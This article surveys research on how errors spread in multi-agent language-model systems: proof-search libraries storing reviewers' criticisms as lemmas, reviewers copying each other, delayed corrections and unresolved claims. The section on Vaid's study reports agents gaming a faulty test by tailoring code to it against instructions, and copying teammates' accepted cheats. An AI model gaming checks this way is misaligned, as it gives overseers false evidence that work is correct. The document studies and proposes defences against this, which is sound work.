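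When proofs share a premise, an error in it affects all of them at once. If 5% of accepted lemmas are wrong and each of 100 proofs relies on a different one, about five proofs will have a false premise. If all 100 rely on the same lemma, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that every proof has a false premise. It therefore makes sense to check a result more carefully when more work depends on it.

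### A proof search that stored criticism as fact

In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) recorded every model call in a system that searched for a proof in coding theory. In the problem, Alice and Bob exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them. The goal is to find the largest share of all the bits that the adversary can erase while Bob can still recover Alice's message. Earlier work had shown that this limit lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

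In this system, one agent writes a proof attempt, and a coordinator checks only whether the attempt claims to be complete. If it does, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each review it, and all three must approve. An extractor then collects lemmas from the attempts and reviews and adds them to a library that later provers can search. Three runs, each with a different model as the prover, took 186 hours and cost $5,694.

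Of 37 attempts, 12 reached the verifiers and none passed. In 10 of those 12, the Claude verifier failed, returning unreadable output eight times and an error twice. The system recorded each failure as a rejection, which made approval impossible because the vote had to be unanimous. The runs finished normally, and nothing in their results distinguished these failures from real rejections. The cause is unclear, though Xu and colleagues suspect the software that parsed the model's answers.

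In three cases, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that the GPT verifier rejected. All three attempts gave the limit as exactly 2/3. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. But the system stops after an approval, and one of the three runs never sent anything to the verifiers, so a Gemini-only system would have made at most two announcements. No expert has judged the three attempts. The study also can't show whether the protection came from using a different model or just from getting a second opinion.

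The library's extractor kept only statements that the source both stated and proved. That rule is sensible for proofs, but reviewers often derive something just to show that an argument fails. One reviewer pointed out that solving p = 1/2 − p/8 gives 4/9, not 5/8 as the attempt had claimed. The library stored this correction as a lemma, so a later prover would see it as an established fact about the problem. Other stored statements were true but useless, such as that p exceeds 3/5 when p lies between 3/5 and 4/5.

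Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. A few of these may have come from Gemini's three approving reviews, which Xu and colleagues count along with the criticisms. The library agent passed these lemmas on to provers, citing at least one of the 24 in 174 of its 1,469 answers (12%). Of those 174 answers, 168 went to the run that never reached verification, so its provers were reading lemmas from reviews of other runs' work.

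The extractor was much better at resisting bad proofs than bad reviews, which it wasn't designed to screen as carefully. It took an average of 0.25 lemmas per attempt from eight attempts in which a test prompt had told the prover to invent an argument, compared with 3.82 per genuine attempt.

Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the 24 lemmas did any harm, which would require comparing runs with and without them. The other 69 lemmas were also unverified, since no attempt ever passed. The percentages come from three runs on one problem, with only 12 verification events, so they are weak evidence about other systems. The logs are better evidence that these failures can happen and that a system can finish without anyone noticing them.

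### Reviewers who read earlier reviews

A verdict can also spread directly to the next reviewer. Suppose three verifiers each accept 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work, but the second and third copy the first one's verdict half the time. The table compares these verifiers with independent ones when the generator is right 40% of the time.

| | Wrong work accepted | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
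| One verifier | 20% | 75% |
| Majority of three, with copying | 18% | 78% |
| Majority of three, independent | 10% | 86% |

Copying removes most of the panel's benefit but makes the panel look more reliable, because its members agree more often. The three members unanimously accept 7% of wrong work, compared with 0.8% if they are independent.

Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a December 2026 study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues in which eight models reviewed 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but did not agree any better with human ratings.

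Nine AI adjudicators also decided which papers to accept. All nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favors the human reviews because the conferences had used them to make their decisions. Those decisions also aren't ground truth. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence of copying than the adjudicators' decisions.

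The eight AI reviews together also left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had named. An adjudicator who sees only the reviews is unlikely to consider an objection that appears in none of them.

### Cheating that spreads once a check accepts it

Agents can learn what a verifier accepts by seeing other agents' accepted work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input. In most experiments, a program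 accepted any code that passed the visible tests, so every successful cheat was a false accept.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Follow-up experiments changed what the record or the team chat contained. These rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

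| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat marked as accepted | 96% |
| The same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, plus a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no mark, plus the same warning | 20% |

Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection against other agents copying it. The AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. The reviewer and the agents ran on the same model, which could evidently recognize a cheat when reviewing and still copy it when programming.

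Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy cheats. Seeing a cheat accepted may suggest to agents that cheating is allowed, which would explain why changing only the label on the same code changed how many agents copied it. A cheat also shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution could pass, and this would explain why they copied rejected cheats. Permission can have an effect even without an example. When lone agents' instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who saw an empty record without that sentence.

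Other models varied widely. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% without one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the setting.

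Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% also cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record the first time. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% versus 32%).

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

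These tasks made cheating unusually tempting, because honest work could not pass the tests. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates therefore don't predict what would happen in a normal project, where most tests are correct.

### Corrections that arrive late

Even correct verdicts can do harm if they arrive late. Itkin (2026) models this mathematically in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, representing each agent's belief as a number that a verifier pushes toward the truth.

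Suppose a group's estimate of some quantity is 10 too high. In each round, the verifier subtracts 80% of the error from two rounds earlier. The first three corrections all respond to the original error, so they move the estimate from 10 too high to 14 too low. Later corrections push it back up too far. After eight rounds it is more than 21 too high, and the swings keep growing. If the verifier subtracts 30% instead, the estimate overshoots a little and then settles.

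In the basic case, the rule is

next error = a × (current error) − β × (error δ rounds earlier)

where β is the strength of the correction, δ is the delay, and a, between 0 and 1, describes how much of the error remains after agents have moved toward their neighbors' beliefs. Some of those neighbors always hold the correct belief. When a is close to 1, the error settles only if β is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). This threshold is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two, 0.45 for three and 0.28 for five. The longer the delay, the gentler the corrections have to be.

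The model assumes that the verifier is always correct, that all corrections have the same strength and delay, and that any two connected agents influence each other equally. An ordinary verifier's accept-or-reject verdict has no numerical strength, so a builder can't apply the threshold to it directly.

Itkin tested the model in three ways:

- In a simulated network of ten agents, with corrections that level off for large errors, oscillation began at the first tested strength above the predicted threshold.
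- Six language models estimated numerical quantities while an outside program calculated the delayed corrections and the prompt told the agents to follow them. For five of the six, the estimates varied significantly more with a delay of five rounds than with none.
- A language model acted as the verifier on 400 factual questions, again with a delay of five rounds or none. The results didn't show whether the delay made errors vary more or less, largely because the agents often declined to answer.

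The second test shows that language models can pass on a delayed correction, but the program imposed the rule that the theoretical model assumes. The third test is closer to ordinary verification, and it was inconclusive. In a September 2026 revision, Itkin corrected the delays reported for earlier experiments and withdrew a claim about how well the theoretical model had identified unstable runs. Oscillation caused by ordinary verifiers is therefore still a prediction. A simple precaution is to label every correction with the version of the work it applies to, so that the generator can ignore the correction if the part it addresses has since changed.

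### Groups of claims that the checks can't settle

Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, borrow a model from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct lost bits from known relations between the bits. Here each bit represents whether a claim is valid, and the relations come from checks that cover several claims at once. In this model, verifiers can fail to answer and messages can get lost, but verdicts are never wrong.

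The paper's example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. Step 3 wrongly rewrites 2k + 2j as 2(k + j + 1). One agent checks each step, and three further checks test whether a group of steps is consistent.

| Check | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 and 2, separately | Both valid | |
| Steps 3 and 4, separately | No verdict | |
| Steps 1 and 4 together | Pass | Step 4 is valid |
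| Steps 1, 2 and 3 together | Fail | Step 3 is wrong, since 1 and 2 are valid |
| Steps 2, 3 and 4 together | No verdict | |

A pass confirms every step in the group, while a failure identifies the wrong step only if all the others are known to be valid. Suppose the agent checking step 2 had also returned no verdict. The failed check would then not show whether step 2 or step 3 was wrong, and further discussion could not settle it. Coding theorists call a group of steps left unresolved in this way a stopping set. A new check on steps 1 and 2 alone could resolve it. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove that well-chosen cross-checks remove every stopping set up to a given size, provided the new checks return verdicts.

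The system can also fail because every check that covers the flaw returns nothing, or because a verdict never reaches the agent that needs it. These problems need different fixes, such as another verifier or a more reliable message format. The paper proves that a single failure rate can't represent all three kinds of missing information, so a builder has to measure them separately.

For large tasks, the model predicts what share of claims will stay unresolved. This share can jump when slightly more claims lack a verdict of their own. The standard example in coding theory uses parity checks, which report only whether the number of valid claims in a group is odd or even. Suppose each claim belongs to three checks, each check covers six claims, and the checks never fail. If 42% of claims have no verdict of their own, the checks eventually resolve almost all of them. If 45% have none, about 32%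 of all claims stay unresolved. The jump occurs at about 43%. When checks can fail, some claims will usually stay unresolved, so the builder has to choose an acceptable share and find the failure rates that meet it.

These predictions assume a large network in which the checks form few short loops. In the paper's numerical tests, short loops left some more claims unresolved. The paper also explains how to estimate the failure rates from a real system's logs.

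Its biggest limitation is the assumption that verdicts are never wrong. In the example, if the check on steps 1 to 3 had passed by mistake, it would have confirmed the faulty step. No other result would have contradicted it, so the system would have declared the whole proof valid. Letting one verdict settle several claims reduces the harm from missing verdicts but increases the harm from wrong ones.

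### How much the architecture contains errors

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared architectures with different amounts of checking across 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Decentralized agents debated with each other. Centralized systems had an orchestrator that divided the work and checked the results, and hybrid systems also let the other agents message each other.

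| Architecture | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a system that failed every task would not double that rate. The figures 17.2 and 4.4 therefore can't be ratios of failed tasks, although people often quote them as if independent agents made 17 times as many errors as a single agent and centralized ones about four times as many.

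The current version of the paper separates the two measures. The task-level measure divides a multi-agent system's failure rate by a single agent's. The table's values come from average success rates, while the paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-based measure uses the tokens in execution logs to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. An architecture can waste a lot of computation and still fail only slightly more tasks than a single agent.

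On average, centralized checking prevented most of the loss seen with independent agents but did not beat a single agent. Results varied greatly between tasks. On financial analysis, centralized systems solved 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, centralized systems solved 28.2% and single agents 56.8%. On command-line tasks, independent agents did better than centralized ones, 35.0% to 27.8%, although each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

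The trace-based measure also had no significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination. They assigned one value to each architecture, so the analysis can't easily separate the measure from other differences between architectures. A centralized orchestrator both divides the work and checks it, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checking alone contributed.

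### Keeping a wrong verdict from spreading

Reviewers should record a verdict before they see anyone else's. The automated reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) collects five independent reviews of a paper, then another model combines them in the role of a conference's area chair. If reviewers later discuss their objections, the system should keep both their first and final verdicts so that a builder can check, on work with known ground truth, whether discussion corrects mistakes or only produces agreement. Independent reviews don't prevent mistakes that all the reviewers make, as when ten reviewers endorsed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL.

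The word "accepted" should appear only after the strongest check has run. Vaid recommends running hidden tests and letting honest agents warn the team before any work is marked "accepted", since warnings worked much better on cheats that had not yet been marked. In one experiment with unmarked cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. Warnings in the team chat reduced cheating, but a note in the record beside an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

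Each claim in shared storage needs to carry its history:

- the statement and the assumptions it depends on
- its source, such as a proof, a test or a criticism of a particular attempt
- its status: confirmed, refuted, unverified or awaiting a check that failed to run
- the verifier and the version of the work it checked
- the other claims it relies on

Agents have to see this information whenever they retrieve the claim. In the proof-search library, tagging a statement as part of the refutation of a particular attempt would have prevented a prover from mistaking it for an established result. Xu and colleagues also suggest not extracting lemmas from criticism, which is easier but loses any useful lemmas it contains.

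When a result is overturned, the system can use the links between claims to withdraw whatever depended on it. Suppose results A and B both use a lemma that turns out to be false, but B also has a separate proof. The system should mark A and anything that depends on it as unverified, and leave B alone. A might still be true, so marking it as refuted would create a new error. If a verifier wrongly rejected a claim, the system can use the same links to reopen work that agents abandoned because of the rejection. The proof-search system stored links from attempts to their lemmas but never used them for this.

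Marking work as overturned may not stop agents from copying it. In Vaid's experiments, 68% of agents still copied a cheat after reading that an audit had reversed its acceptance. It is probably safer to remove overturned work from the material agents normally read and to restart any agent that has used it, though Vaid notes that nobody has tested whether removal stops the spread. A builder can test this procedure before release by planting a false claim, letting other agents build on it, overturning it, and measuring how much of their later work still depends on it.
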